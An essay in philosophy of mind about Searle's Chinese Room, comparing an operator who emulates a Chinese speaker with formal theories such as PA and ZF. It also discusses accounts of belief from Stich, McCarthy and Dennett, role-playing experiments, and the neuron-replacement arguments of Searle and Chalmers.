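An emulator can sometimes use the emulated theory's results without accepting the whole theory. How much it must trust the theory depends on the kind of sentence the theory has proved.

Suppose ZF proves that a certain program will eventually stop. A person who has no confidence in ZF can run the program. If it stops after a million steps, RA can prove that it does by reproducing every step. The person may have chosen the program because of ZF's proof, but RA's proof doesn't rely on ZF. If the program is still running after a million steps, the person can't tell whether it will stop later or ZF is wrong. Even a consistent theory can prove that a program stops when it doesn't. If PA is consistent, so is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", and that theory proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will eventually stop.

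Believing that ZF is consistent is enough to accept its proof of a claim about every number, provided a program can check the claim for each number separately. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is a claim of this kind. If it were false, a finite calculation would show that some even number is a counterexample, and ZF could reproduce that calculation. If ZF also proved the conjecture, it would be inconsistent. Someone who thinks that infinite sets are a fiction but believes that ZF is consistent can therefore accept a ZF proof of the conjecture.

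Con(PA) is also a claim of this kind, because a program can check for each number that it doesn't code a PA proof of 0 = 1. If we add "ZF is consistent" to PA, the resulting theory proves Con(PA) without needing the full reflection principle. But it can be hard to know whether a theory is consistent. Koellner gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The logician Georg Kreisel showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to a claim of the same checkable kind. If we add that claim to PA as an axiom, the new theory is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, so nobody can know that the theory is consistent without being able to settle the hypothesis.

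Another way to borrow is to prove that the stronger theory adds no new theorems of a certain kind. Logicians call this a conservation result. In a simple case, we add the symbol "<" and its definition to RA. The new theory proves sentences that RA can't express, but RA already proves any of its theorems that don't contain "<".

A more useful example is the axiom of choice, which allows mathematicians to choose one member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule. Some mathematicians have doubted this axiom. Gödel's work in the 1930s implies that if ZF with the axiom of choice proves a sentence of arithmetic, ZF proves it without the axiom. A doubter can therefore use the axiom to prove something about whole numbers and be sure that a proof without it exists. This gives the doubter no reason to believe the axiom. No such result covers all of arithmetic for PA and ZF, because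 ZF proves Con(PA), a sentence of arithmetic that PA doesn't prove.

An operator who could read the room's answers could adopt beliefs from them in similar ways. If an answer gave two factors of a large number, he could check it by multiplying them. If it said that the customer hadn't eaten his hamburger, he would have to read the story or trust the room.

### Whether there is anyone to understand Chinese

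The arithmetic example refutes the general rule that an emulated system lacks whatever its emulator lacks. It also refutes a version of the premise Searle used when he let the man memorise the rulebook, which was that a system wholly inside the man can't understand anything he doesn't. PA can prove "ZF proves Con(PA)" by writing out the number that codes the ZF proof, so the PA proof contains the whole ZF proof in coded form, much as the man contains the whole program. PA still doesn't prove Con(PA), even though ZF does. Searle could reply that a premise about what people understand needn't hold for what theories prove, but he would then have to defend it for understanding in particular.

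None of this shows that anyone in the room understands Chinese. ZF's axioms settle what it proves, so ZF proves Con(PA) whether or not anyone ever works through the proof, in PA or otherwise. We can compare the two theories because we know what each proves. In the room, we know that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but it is disputed whether running the program creates someone who does. The comparison with ZF assumes that there is such a person, since otherwise nothing in the room corresponds to ZF.

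Searle could also point out that ZF is as formal as the rulebook, since a program can check its proofs by the shapes of their symbols. On his view, neither ZF nor PA understands that PA is consistent, and only the mathematicians who read the proof do. The example would then show that one formal system can derive a string that another can't, but not that either system understands anything.

Marchal did believe that the emulated speaker would understand, but he reached this conclusion from a further premise. In his 2004 paper he calls this premise computationalism, and he divides it into three parts:

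- There is some level of description at which a doctor could replace a person's parts, including the brain, with correctly working digital ones, and the person would notice no change. Marchal calls this the "yes doctor" hypothesis.
- All universal digital machines can compute the same functions. This is a version of Church's thesis, named after the logician Alonzo Church.
- The truths of arithmetic hold independently of people and of the physical universe.

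If the "yes doctor" hypothesis is true, and the rulebook reproduces a particular Chinese speaker in fine enough detail, then that speaker's understanding should survive in the room. Searle rejects the hypothesis because a digital replacement might lack the brain's causal powers. Marchal (2023) wants to find out what follows from the hypothesis. He tells readers in *The Amoeba's Secret* that he won't defend it and will keep his own philosophical opinions private.

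Marchal's charge therefore combines two claims. The first is that the emulator's ignorance doesn't show that the emulated believer is ignorant. The examples from arithmetic support this, whatever minds turn out to be. The second is that the emulated Chinese speaker genuinely understands Chinese. This claim depends on the "yes doctor" hypothesis, so using it against Searle assumes what he denies.

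Even someone who accepts the hypothesis can't conclude that every successful Chinese Room contains an understander. Nobody would expect to survive having their brain replaced by a program like SAM. Marchal also argued that we can never know which level of description is fine enough, so on his view people outside the room could only bet that the program emulates someone who understands.

### The contrast with Lucas and Penrose

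Other philosophers have used Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds are not machines. In 1961 J. R. Lucas argued that for any machine supposed to match the human mind, there is a true sentence that people can prove but the machine can't. Roger Penrose developed the idea in books published in 1989 and 1994. If they were right, the theorem Marchal used to distinguish between two machines would refute his premise.

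But Gödel's theorem implies only that if we know a machine proves nothing false, then we also know something it can't prove, namely that it is consistent. To conclude that people can prove what a machine can't, Lucas and Penrose need us to know that whatever machine is supposed to match us proves nothing false. *Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments* (Buechner, 2020) reports Hilary Putnam's objection that the machine's program might be too long for anyone to read. People then couldn't prove the program consistent any more than the machine could.

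Koellner makes the objection precise. He considers an idealised human mind with no limits on time or memory, and sets out strong principles about what it can prove. William Reinhardt showed that these principles allow the mind to prove exactly the same mathematical results as some machine, though the mind couldn't know which machine. Timothy Carlson later showed that the mind could even know that it matched some machine, again without knowing which.

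Marchal agreed with this criticism and thought incompleteness was good news for the view that we are machines. ZF can prove something about PA that PA can't, although a computer could list the theorems of either theory, so a similar gap between a person and PA would show only that the person isn't PA. Marchal thought people know PA to be correct and took this to show that they are "richer" than PA. He didn't know whether he was richer than ZF.

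Penrose has since written that trust is important in mathematics because we have to trust that the rules we use are sound. Buechner replies that if trust is what lets people go beyond a formal system, Penrose needs to show that machines can't trust, and he hasn't. PA would also need trust to borrow Con(PA) from ZF, and we can supply that trust by adding an axiom. Following an axiom may not amount to trusting anything, but anyone who claims this needs a reason other than Gödel's theorem.

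### Proving and believing

The comparison between PA and the operator treats what a theory proves as what it believes. Marchal adopts this as a definition, on which a machine believes a sentence if and only if it asserts that sentence. He also considers machines that believe every truth of elementary logic and everything that follows from their beliefs by simple steps. No human being believes that much, and Koellner points out that most logical truths contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. People also hold beliefs they can't prove, and sometimes beliefs that contradict each other.

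Marchal's definition also doesn't settle the case of the Chinese Room itself. When PA runs ZF, it proves sentences that begin "ZF proves that", and this opening distinguishes what ZF proves from what PA proves. Suppose we build a machine that searches for PA theorems of this kind, removes the opening words and prints the rest. It will print "PA is consistent" and everything else that ZF proves. If asserting is believing, and whatever the machine prints counts as its assertion, the machine believes all of ZF's theorems. Searle's operator is like this machine, because he hands over the Chinese symbols that mean "No, he did not" without writing "the program's answer is" in front of them. To say that he doesn't believe this, we first have to say that the assertion isn't his, and Marchal's definition gives no way to decide whose it is.

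Still, for the argument to work, belief only has to resemble proof in one respect, which is that a system can emulate a process without gaining what the process achieves. Calculation seems different, since a laptop that emulates a pocket calculator also gets the right answers. Searle's example is good evidence that belief is more like proof, because the man runs the whole program without forming an opinion about the customer.

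PA's axioms don't change, so if PA is consistent, it will never prove Con(PA), however many ZF proofs it checks. But a mathematician who works through ZF's proof of Con(PA), understands it and trusts ZF will normally come to believe that PA is consistent, and she will still be the same person. The theorems about PA therefore don't show whether a human operator who spent years with the rulebook would keep all his old beliefs and acquire no new ones.

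## What it takes to hold a belief, and when emulating a believer changes the emulator

We can't use Marchal's definition, on which a machine believes whatever it asserts, to decide whether the operator believes the answers he hands out. Most accounts of human belief require more than assertion. To compare them, suppose someone outside the room asks in Chinese about a nearby footbridge. The operator follows his rules and returns symbols that mean "The bridge is unsafe". At the end of his shift, he walks onto the bridge, though he is cautious and would have taken the ferry if anyone had warned him in English.

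The natural explanation is that he doesn't believe the bridge is unsafe. The main accounts of belief all support this explanation, but they differ on what he lacks.

### The man on the bridge

On one account, believing something is being disposed to act, speak and feel in certain ways. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater tells people so and objects if they deny it, but he also skates warily, shudders and imagines accidents. The operator crosses the bridge calmly, thinking about dinner, so on this account he does not hold the belief he emulates.

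A person can produce a sentence without asserting it, so the warning the operator handed over may only look like one of the right dispositions. A court interpreter who says "I was at home that night" isn't telling the judge where she was. She at least knows what the sentence means, whereas the operator doesn't know that he has warned anyone and, if we asked him in English, would say that the bridge is fine.

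Some people's words and actions conflict. A tourist may sincerely say that a glass-floored bridge is safe and still be unable to step onto it. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that in such cases the states behind speech and the states behind other behaviour have equally good claims to be beliefs. What the operator would say for himself, by contrast, agrees with what he does.

On a second account, a believer stores a representation of what he believes and uses it in reasoning and deciding. If the man has memorised the rules and records, a Chinese sentence about the bridge may well be in his head. If storing the sentence were enough, he would count as believing it, so the account must also require that he use it. He chooses his way home using what he knows in English, and the Chinese sentence plays no part in the choice.

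Dennett's test for belief is whether we can predict what something will do by treating it as an agent that acts sensibly given its beliefs and goals. He held that such predictions work when they pick out a real pattern in behaviour. If we credit the operator with the belief that the bridge is unsafe, we will wrongly predict that he takes the ferry. But we need that same belief to predict the Chinese answers, for instance that the reply to "Should I take my children across?" will mean "No". When the operator has memorised everything, one body produces both patterns, since his written answers fit the belief but his own actions don't. Anyone who assigned both patterns to a single believer would have trouble predicting either.

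Searle required real beliefs to have "direction of fit, propositional content, and conditions of satisfaction". The content is what someone believes, here that the bridge is unsafe. The belief is satisfied if the bridge is unsafe. Its direction of fit means that it is supposed to match the world, so it is mistaken if the bridge is sound. A wish for a safer bridge isn't mistaken just because the bridge is dangerous. The operator does believe that the rulebook specifies the marks he copied. That belief is false if he misread the page, whether or not the bridge is safe.

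In later work, Searle also held that a state can be about something only if it could, in principle, become conscious. The operator can concentrate on the marks for as long as he likes without consciously thinking about the bridge.

The accounts differ on whether anyone else believes that the bridge is unsafe. By Dennett's test, the emulated Chinese speaker could count as a believer if her answers are varied and sensible enough. By Searle's, she counts as one only if something about the room besides the program produces a conscious mind.

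### States cut off from the rest of a person's reasoning

The stored Chinese sentence helps cause some of the man's behaviour, so we need a reason not to count it as one of his beliefs. The philosopher Stephen Stich (1978) offers one in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, where he calls a state "subdoxastic" if it helps produce beliefs without being a belief itself.

One of his examples is grammar. A speaker of English can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say which rule it breaks. If the speaker's brain stores the rule, it does so in a subdoxastic state. Another of Stich's examples is an experiment in which E. H. Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one with the pupils enlarged. The men regularly found that photograph more attractive but couldn't say why. Something in them had registered the size of the pupils, yet we hesitate to say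 they believed the pupils were larger.

Stich thinks two features of beliefs explain this hesitation. The first is access to consciousness. People can normally report what they believe and become aware of it when they attend to it. The second is what he calls inferential integration. Almost any belief can help lead a person to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs.

His example concerns an imaginary rule of grammar, *r*. Suppose you believe that if *r* is a rule of English, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also come to believe that *r* is a rule, you will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if your brain merely stores *r* and uses it to process sentences, you won't draw that conclusion, because the stored rule doesn't combine with your beliefs about Chomsky.

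The same test works for the bridge. The operator believes that if the bridge is unsafe, he should take the ferry. The Chinese sentence in his memory means that the bridge is unsafe, yet he doesn't conclude that he should take the ferry. He may be able to recite the sentence, but that isn't the access Stich has in mind, because he is aware of its sounds or shapes but not its meaning.

*Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a later discussion that shares Stich's title, separates his two features by describing someone who is disposed to judge that a principle of grammar is true and believes that if it is true, Chomsky is mistaken, but isn't disposed to conclude that he is mistaken. Philosophers can disagree about whether that person believes the principle. The operator's case is clearer because he can neither access the content nor reason from it.

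However, the stored rules of grammar in Stich's examples do a narrow job, whereas the Chinese records may support an enormous range of inferences among themselves. For example, the program could combine the sentence about the bridge with records about the ferry timetable and produce an answer that means "Take the six o'clock ferry". The sentence is isolated from the man's beliefs but not from the rest of the Chinese records. Stich's test therefore shows that it isn't one of the man's beliefs, but leaves open whether it is part of someone else's.

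### Using a sentence and mentioning it

Someone who warns a friend, "The bridge is unsafe," uses that sentence to talk about the bridge, while someone who remarks that the sentence has four words only mentions it, because they are talking about the words themselves. Arthur Danto applied this distinction to Searle's room in the title of a 1980 commentary, *The use and mention of terms and the simulation of linguistic understanding*.

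The operator's work gives him beliefs only about Chinese sentences, such as that one string of marks follows another or that he copied a string correctly. To get from these to a belief about the bridge, he needs to know what the string means and accept that it is true. A visitor can meet one of these conditions without the other if he can read a danger sign but thinks it is a prank, or if he trusts whoever put it up but can't read it. A reflection principle, which says that whatever a theory proves is true, would let the operator accept the string as true but wouldn't tell him what it means.

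### The thermostat dispute

Some of these requirements would exclude very simple machines, which John McCarthy thought could have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that it is legitimate to say a machine believes something when the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He distinguished this from when the statement is useful, which is when it helps us understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it.

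McCarthy argued that ascribing beliefs to a machine can be useful even when we have its complete program. We usually can't observe what state the program is in, and simulating it together with its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. A programmer may also find a fault faster by asking which false belief the program has than by reading every line. He thought that talk of beliefs was most straightforward for simple machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we hardly know. The simplest thermostat has three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK.

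Searle replied that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that the study of the mind starts from such facts, so a theory that denies them is false. He asked readers to consider what it would take for a hunk of metal on the wall to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. If the thermostat qualified, he thought, so would the telephone and the light switch, and then "the mind is everywhere". A science of the mind is supposed to explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers, which it couldn't do if thermostats and livers had minds too.

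Searle also thought that because our tools serve our purposes, we naturally describe them as though they shared our thoughts. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, but we don't mean that it knows this the way we know English.

McCarthy answered that he had never claimed that all machinery has beliefs, and that telephones, light switches and calculators do not. By his standard, a system has beliefs when ascribing them is the best way to express what someone knows about it, and the thermostat that a child fools with a candle meets that standard. He compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to deal with collections of zero or one thing, but a number system should still include 0 and 1. A theory of belief should likewise cover the simplest cases, even if we could manage those without it.

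This answers the complaint that minds would be everywhere, but it doesn't meet Searle's demand that the difference between minds and other things be intrinsic to them, because the best way to express someone's knowledge depends partly on that person. A child may need to hear that the thermostat thinks the room is hot, while a heating engineer can talk about a strip of metal that bends as it warms.

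*Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (McCarthy, 1989) gave a better answer for more complicated systems. Searle had written that the operator could interpret the Chinese symbols as chess moves, and that an onlooker could interpret them as stock-market predictions. McCarthy replied that such interpretations fail for all but short texts. Suppose someone decides that the character for "dog" means IBM. He then has to give the characters around it meanings that make the sentence a prediction about IBM. Those characters must keep the same meanings wherever they appear again, and the scheme soon breaks down. A simple substitution cipher in English generally has only one solution once it is more than about 20 letters long.

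McCarthy thought the same would hold for beliefs and goals. If a system's behaviour is rich enough, two observers are very unlikely to find substantially different sets of beliefs that both account for it. Its beliefs would then depend on more than the observer's interpretation, though Searle could still say that a unique description of something as a believer doesn't make it one. McCarthy thought it was optional to say that the system "really has" the beliefs, and added that we have no better basis for ascribing beliefs to one another. His argument is less helpful for the thermostat, whose behaviour is so simple that many descriptions fit it equally well. We could say that it believes the room is too hot, or only that its metal strip is.

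Part of the dispute is about how broadly to use the word "belief", and Stich had a similar disagreement with Gilbert Harman. Harman argued that perception involves inference all the way back to the stimulation of the retina. Since he also thought that people infer things only from their beliefs, he counted retinal stimulations as beliefs. Stich preferred to say that inference can involve states that aren't beliefs. He pointed out that if we extended the word as Harman wanted, we would need a new word for the states we used to call beliefs, because they might still work differently from the others.

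We can say the same about thermostats. The state that makes one turn off the furnace has a single effect and doesn't combine with anything. In *AI prediction case study 3*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh suggest that anyone who agrees with Searle about thermostats could then ask what a more complicated machine would need to have beliefs. Stich's integration is a plausible part of the answer. A heating system that used one temperature reading to order fuel, estimate the bill and warn that the pipes might freeze would have more integration than a thermostat.

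McCarthy's rule doesn't make the operator a believer either, for the same reason that it distinguished Hyde from Jekyll. Saying that the operator thinks the bridge is unsafe wouldn't help us work out where he is going.

### An operator who works out the meanings

So far the man has not learned what the symbols mean, but a real person might. In *The Mechanical Mind* (1995), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim Crane wrote that if the man didn't just memorise the rules but "also started acting in the world of Chinese people", he would probably soon realise what the symbols meant. He might notice that people always kept off the bridge when they saw a certain string.

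Crane's operator has to leave the room to learn this. McCarthy guessed that text alone might be enough. In drafts of his letter, he wrote that a linguist with nothing but a whole Chinese novel could work out most of the words in a year or two. Nobody had tested this guess, and it concerns a linguist trying to decipher the text, whereas the operator is only trying to follow his rules. In Kaernbach's experiment with letters that stood for numbers, people mastered the rules without reporting any knowledge of what the letters meant.

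William Rapaport compared the room with the early life of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. When she was six, her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began spelling words into her hand. Keller learned to repeat the finger movements, but later wrote that she hadn't known she was spelling words or even that words existed. Then Sullivan held one of her hands under a water pump while spelling "water" into the other, and Keller realised that the movements were a name for what she was feeling.

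For a while, Keller was rather like the operator, producing correct symbols without knowing that they were symbols. The comparison supports Rapaport's view that she came to understand a word by linking it to something else in her own mind, since she felt both the spelling and the water. But the operator can link marks only to other marks, not to anything like the water. Keller had also begun to learn speech before her illness, and she used her own gestures to ask for things. Searle could agree that she learned what "water" meant but say she learned it at the pump, not by repeating finger movements.

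In both cases, the learner does something in addition to carrying out the steps. So emulating a believer doesn't give the emulator the believer's understanding, in the sense that carrying out the steps isn't enough, but someone who carries them out can still come to understand them.

### An operator who learns to trust the answers

An operator who has learned Chinese may still disagree with the answers he hands out. He now knows that he has told somebody the bridge is unsafe, but he may think that answer is wrong because he has crossed the bridge every day for a year. He is like the chess expert who writes down a move he considers a blunder.

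Suppose he then checks the room's answers about bridges against the official inspection reports and finds that they are nearly always right. He now believes that the bridge is unsafe and will probably take the ferry. The emulated speaker, if she exists, also believes the bridge is unsafe, but for a different reason. Her answers may depend on records about rusted cables, while he has inferred the danger from the room's accuracy. If he learned that someone had tampered with the rulebook, he would have reason to drop his belief, even if her reasons for hers had not changed.

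The operator could even skip the translation. A miner can conclude that the air is bad when the canary stops singing, although the canary hasn't told him anything. Likewise, if the operator notices that people get hurt on the bridge whenever he has copied out a certain string, he can treat that string as a danger signal without knowing which character means "bridge".

### Reasoning on someone else's behalf

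The operator is unusual because his own reasoning is about shapes, while the reasoning he emulates is about hamburgers and bridges. When people imagine each other's thoughts, their own reasoning and the reasoning they imagine are about the same things. Suppose your friend thinks the bridge is unsafe, and you think it is fine. To predict how she will get home, you might imagine that the bridge is unsafe, ask yourself what you would do, and conclude that she will take the ferry.

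The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in *Simulating Minds* (2006) that people often predict one another in this way. On his simulation theory, you create pretend beliefs and desires that match the other person's, then feed them into the mental process you use to make your own decisions. You attribute the resulting decision, such as to take the ferry, to your friend rather than acting on it. On the main rival view, people predict each other by using a theory of how minds work, for example that those who think a bridge is dangerous usually avoid it. They can then reason about another person's beliefs without pretending to hold them.

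If Goldman is right, people have to keep pretended beliefs separate from real ones, a process he called quarantine. Otherwise, your own belief that the bridge is fine will lead you to predict that your friend walks across, or her belief that it isn't will lead you to wait for the ferry yourself. The operator doesn't need to make this effort, because he doesn't understand the reasoning he is carrying out.

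People often fail to keep their own knowledge out of their predictions about others. In her 1990 doctoral research, the psychologist Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythms of well-known songs for listeners to identify. The tappers, who could hear the tunes in their heads, predicted that listeners would get about half right. The listeners identified 3 out of 120. Simulation theory explains this mistake well, though someone who used a theory of minds could also forget to allow for what the listeners didn't know.

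It is harder to show that another person's beliefs affect us as our own do. In 2010, Ágnes Kovács, Ernő Téglás and Ansgar Endress had adults watch films of a ball rolling behind a screen and press a key if the ball was there when the screen fell. They responded faster if a cartoon character had reason to think the ball was there, even when they themselves had reason to think it wasn't. This suggested that the character's belief affected them much as their own would. In 2015, Jonathan Phillips and colleagues traced the effect to the timing of an attention check in the original films, so the experiment isn't good evidence that the character's belief affected the viewers.

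### Experiments on role-playing

Arguing for a view can change a person's opinion more reliably. In "The Influence of Role Playing on Opinion Change" (1954), the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King asked male students to estimate how many cinemas would survive competition from television, how much meat the country would have, and how long it would take to find a cure for the common cold. Later, in groups of three, each student gave a talk on one of these subjects while the other two listened. The speaker used the experimenters' outline to argue for a lower figure, as though he sincerely believed it. This let Janis and King compare speakers with listeners who had heard the same arguments.

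The speakers' estimates moved further towards the lower figure than the listeners' did on cinemas and meat, but the two groups did not clearly differ on the cold cure. Janis and King noticed that the students who spoke about colds had kept closer to the outline, while those who spoke on the other two topics had added more arguments and examples of their own. They suspected that improvising had caused the larger shifts, although one result out of three was weak evidence for this.

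They tested the idea in a second experiment, published in 1956, using a script about compulsory military service for students. One group read the script silently and then gave a talk without it. A second group read it aloud, and a third only read it silently. The students who improvised changed their opinions most, and reading aloud was no more effective than reading silently. The improvisers were also less satisfied with their performances than those who read aloud, so pride in a good speech doesn't explain the result.

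Of these groups, the students who read aloud were most like the operator, although they understood every word. The improvisers had to find reasons for the view they were presenting, and they looked among things they already believed. If a student thought of a good reason to expect fewer cinemas, it was still a good reason after he stopped acting.

Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith offered a different explanation in 1959. They had students do a very boring task, then paid some of them to tell the next person it was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to +5, students who received $1 later rated the task 1.35 on average, compared with −0.05 for those who received $20 and −0.45 for those who hadn't told anyone this. Festinger and Carlsmith thought a dollar was too little to justify the lie, so the students who received it reduced their discomfort by deciding the task hadn't been so bad.

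A large replication has cast doubt on this explanation. David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues (2024) had 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories write essays. Some argued against their own opinion after being reminded that they could refuse, some did so with less choice, and others chose to write on a neutral topic. If discomfort causes the change, the first group's attitudes should have changed more than the second's, but the researchers found no significant difference between them. People who argued against their own opinion did end up with different attitudes from those who wrote neutral essays, so the effect of arguing for a view seems better supported than this explanation of it.

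These experiments refute the claim that people can play a believer's part without any effect on their own beliefs, but they don't show that playing the part is the same as sharing the beliefs. They measured how far people moved towards a position, and many participants presumably still rejected it. A student who has argued that most cinemas will close may slightly lower his estimate of how many will stay open, for reasons he now accepts, without believing everything he said.

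## Whether an emulated brain has the original's beliefs

Playing a part may shift an actor's own beliefs a little, but that doesn't tell us whether the character believes anything. In the Chinese Room, the answer may depend on the program. We can easily say that SAM emulates nobody, but it is much harder to say this about a program that reproduces one Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron.

Suppose researchers scan the brain of a woman in Chengdu who has just read the story about the burnt hamburger and believes that the customer left without eating. Their program computes what each of her neurons would do next and answers questions about the story as she would. By then, she may have gone home and forgotten the story. Does anyone in the laboratory believe that the customer didn't eat?

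### Water pipes

In what Searle called the brain simulator reply, AI researchers at Berkeley and MIT imagined a program that simulates the actual sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker who understands stories in Chinese. They argued that if we deny that the machine understands the stories, we should also deny that the speaker does, because the same thing is happening at the level of the synapses, the connections between neurons.

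Searle thought this was an odd thing for supporters of strong AI to say. They had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain, much as a programmer can understand a program without knowing about the computer's circuits. This is a fair complaint about their research plans, but it doesn't show whether the machine would understand.

In Searle's main answer, the man in the room operates an elaborate set of water pipes instead of manipulating symbols. Each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up in an English rulebook which valves to turn on and off. Once he has turned the right valves, the Chinese answer comes out at the other end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and he found it absurd that the two together might.

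In the original room, Searle could appeal to the fact that he himself wouldn't understand Chinese, which he was in a good position to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he has lost this advantage here. The man only helps the system run, and our verdict relies on an intuition that waterworks don't understand, like the one Leibniz relied on in his mill example. The man's ignorance doesn't support the verdict, since we would expect it whether or not the pipes understood anything.

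Searle added that the man could in principle memorise the layout and do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination. This makes the man's ignorance relevant again, but the argument then depends again on the principle that no part of a person can understand what the person doesn't. Copeland had found that principle undefended.

Searle concluded that the program "is simulating the wrong things about the brain" because it reproduces the order in which neurons fire but not the brain's power to produce intentional states. The water pipes in his example lack that power if it comes from brain chemistry, but may have it if it comes from the way neurons affect one another. The example gives us no way to tell which is true. Ray Kurzweil objected that Searle's reasoning would seem to show that brains don't understand either, since they work by changing the concentrations of neurotransmitters, which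 mean nothing in themselves.

In the interview *John Searle*, Almond (2009) asked Searle about a computer model of a scanned brain. Searle answered that the model's level of detail made no difference, whether it stopped at neurons or went down to subatomic particles.

### A nation of neurons

Ned Block had already imagined people doing the work of neurons in a 1978 example. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, everyone in China gets a list of phone numbers. At a set time, certain citizens, who act as the inputs, ring the people on their lists. Anyone whose phone rings then rings the people on his own list, and so on. Nobody needs to speak, because only the pattern of calls matters. The lists make this pattern match the firing of neurons in a person in pain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each of China's 1.4 billion people would stand in for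 about 60 of them.

Block doubted that the nation would be in pain when none of its citizens was. He was mainly interested in qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how pain hurts or red looks. Beliefs may be different. One could consistently hold that the nation feels nothing but still understands a story, because understanding depends on how a system is organised.

In *Consciousness & the Philosophers* (1997), Searle argued that it is counterintuitive to think the population of China as a whole, or a system of beer cans or ping-pong balls, could have beliefs, desires, pains or itches. David Chalmers answered in *Response to Searle* that a trillion interacting neurons can produce consciousness, so it is not especially absurd that a trillion silicon chips or people might too. Even Harnad, who agreed with Searle about computer programs, admitted that he couldn't imagine how a lump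 of neurons could think.

These replies show that the strangeness of a thinking nation isn't good evidence that a nation can't think, but they give no evidence that it can. We know that lumps of neurons can think because we are examples, but we have no comparable example of a nation that thinks by telephone.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

A different thought experiment starts with someone who certainly has beliefs. In 1980 Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing more and more of your brain cells with chips that respond to inputs exactly as the cells did. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that you would keep speaking as before, except that "you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn, a critic of Searle, meant this as an awkward consequence of Searle's view. On that view, if you warned a friend before and after the operations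 that a bridge was unsafe, your friend would take the ferry both times, even though you meant nothing by the second warning.

The encyclopedia connects this case with the Chinese Room. A patient has a neuron that no longer works, and surgeons put a remote-controlled artificial one beside it. When the neighbouring neurons stimulate the artificial one, a light goes on in Searle's room, and he follows his rules to work some switches. The artificial neuron then releases its chemicals as the old one would have. Neither Searle nor the patient knows about the arrangement. As the disease spreads, Searle takes over more and more neurons. Nobody would expect the patient to stop understanding when he loses the first neuron, and it is hard to say which later loss would make him stop.

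In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) develops gradual replacement into an argument about conscious experience. He specifies a system's functional organisation by its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on external inputs. He argues that experience is an organisational invariant, meaning that any system with the same organisation as a conscious one, at a fine enough level of detail, will have the same experiences.

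Suppose this is false, and a silicon copy of Chalmers, which he calls Robot, has no experiences. We can imagine a series of cases between Chalmers and Robot, each with a few more chips than the last. At one end, Chalmers is at a basketball game, seeing bright red and yellow uniforms, hearing fans shout and feeling a throbbing headache. At the other end, Robot is in the same seat and experiences nothing. Somewhere along the series, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.

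If experience vanished suddenly as neurons were replaced, replacing a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience, and putting it back could switch the field on again. Chalmers thought this very unlikely, since no known law of nature has such jumps. If experience faded instead, someone partway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see only a tepid pink, hear a distant rumble and feel a slight twinge. Because his functional organisation hasn't changed, Joe would still exclaim about the bright red uniforms and might complain about the noise. He would be wrong about almost everything he is experiencing, even though he reasons as well as Chalmers does. Some people who have gone blind also insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired. Chalmers found it more plausible that experience wouldn't fade at all.

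Searle had described a different outcome in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), which Chalmers quotes. As doctors implant the chips in your brain, you realise you are going blind. They hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you can't see anything, but you hear your own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." You correctly believe that you have gone blind, but you can't tell anyone.

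Chalmers replied that there is nowhere in the system for these new beliefs to be. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, when you could see and believed that you could, and Searle isn't suggesting that the chips believe you are blind. So nothing physical would correspond to your thought that you can't see, or to your horror at hearing your own voice. This is a good reply, and it is especially awkward for Searle because he held that brain processes cause beliefs.

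Searle could have said instead that Joe's beliefs fade along with his experiences. On that view, Joe isn't massively mistaken, because he only partly believes what he says. Chalmers assumes that Joe's judgements survive because their causal role does, and Searle rejected that account of judgement. So the argument works best against people who think the chips would preserve all of someone's beliefs but not their experiences. Anyone who thinks the beliefs would fade too has to explain what it is to half-believe that a bridge is unsafe while giving all the usual reasons and taking the ferry every time.

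Chalmers thought his second argument was stronger. Suppose a silicon copy of you sees blue where you see red. If surgeons replace your brain with silicon a tenth at a time, at least one step must make a noticeable difference, because ten unnoticeable steps couldn't take you from red to blue. Suppose they instead install the chips for that step as a backup circuit, with a switch between the chips and your neurons. As they flip the switch back and forth, your experience of the apple on your desk changes from red to blue and back. But the chips do just what the neurons did, so you notice nothing, even if you are staring at the apple. Chalmers found this very hard to believe.

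Both arguments assume that rational people who pay attention can tell roughly what they are experiencing. This assumption may not hold for someone whose brain is half silicon, because our evidence for it comes from people with ordinary brains. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen argues that we can also reject the first argument if consciousness has vague boundaries and conscious brain activity has a certain holistic structure. Chalmers himself called his case a plausibility argument, not a proof.

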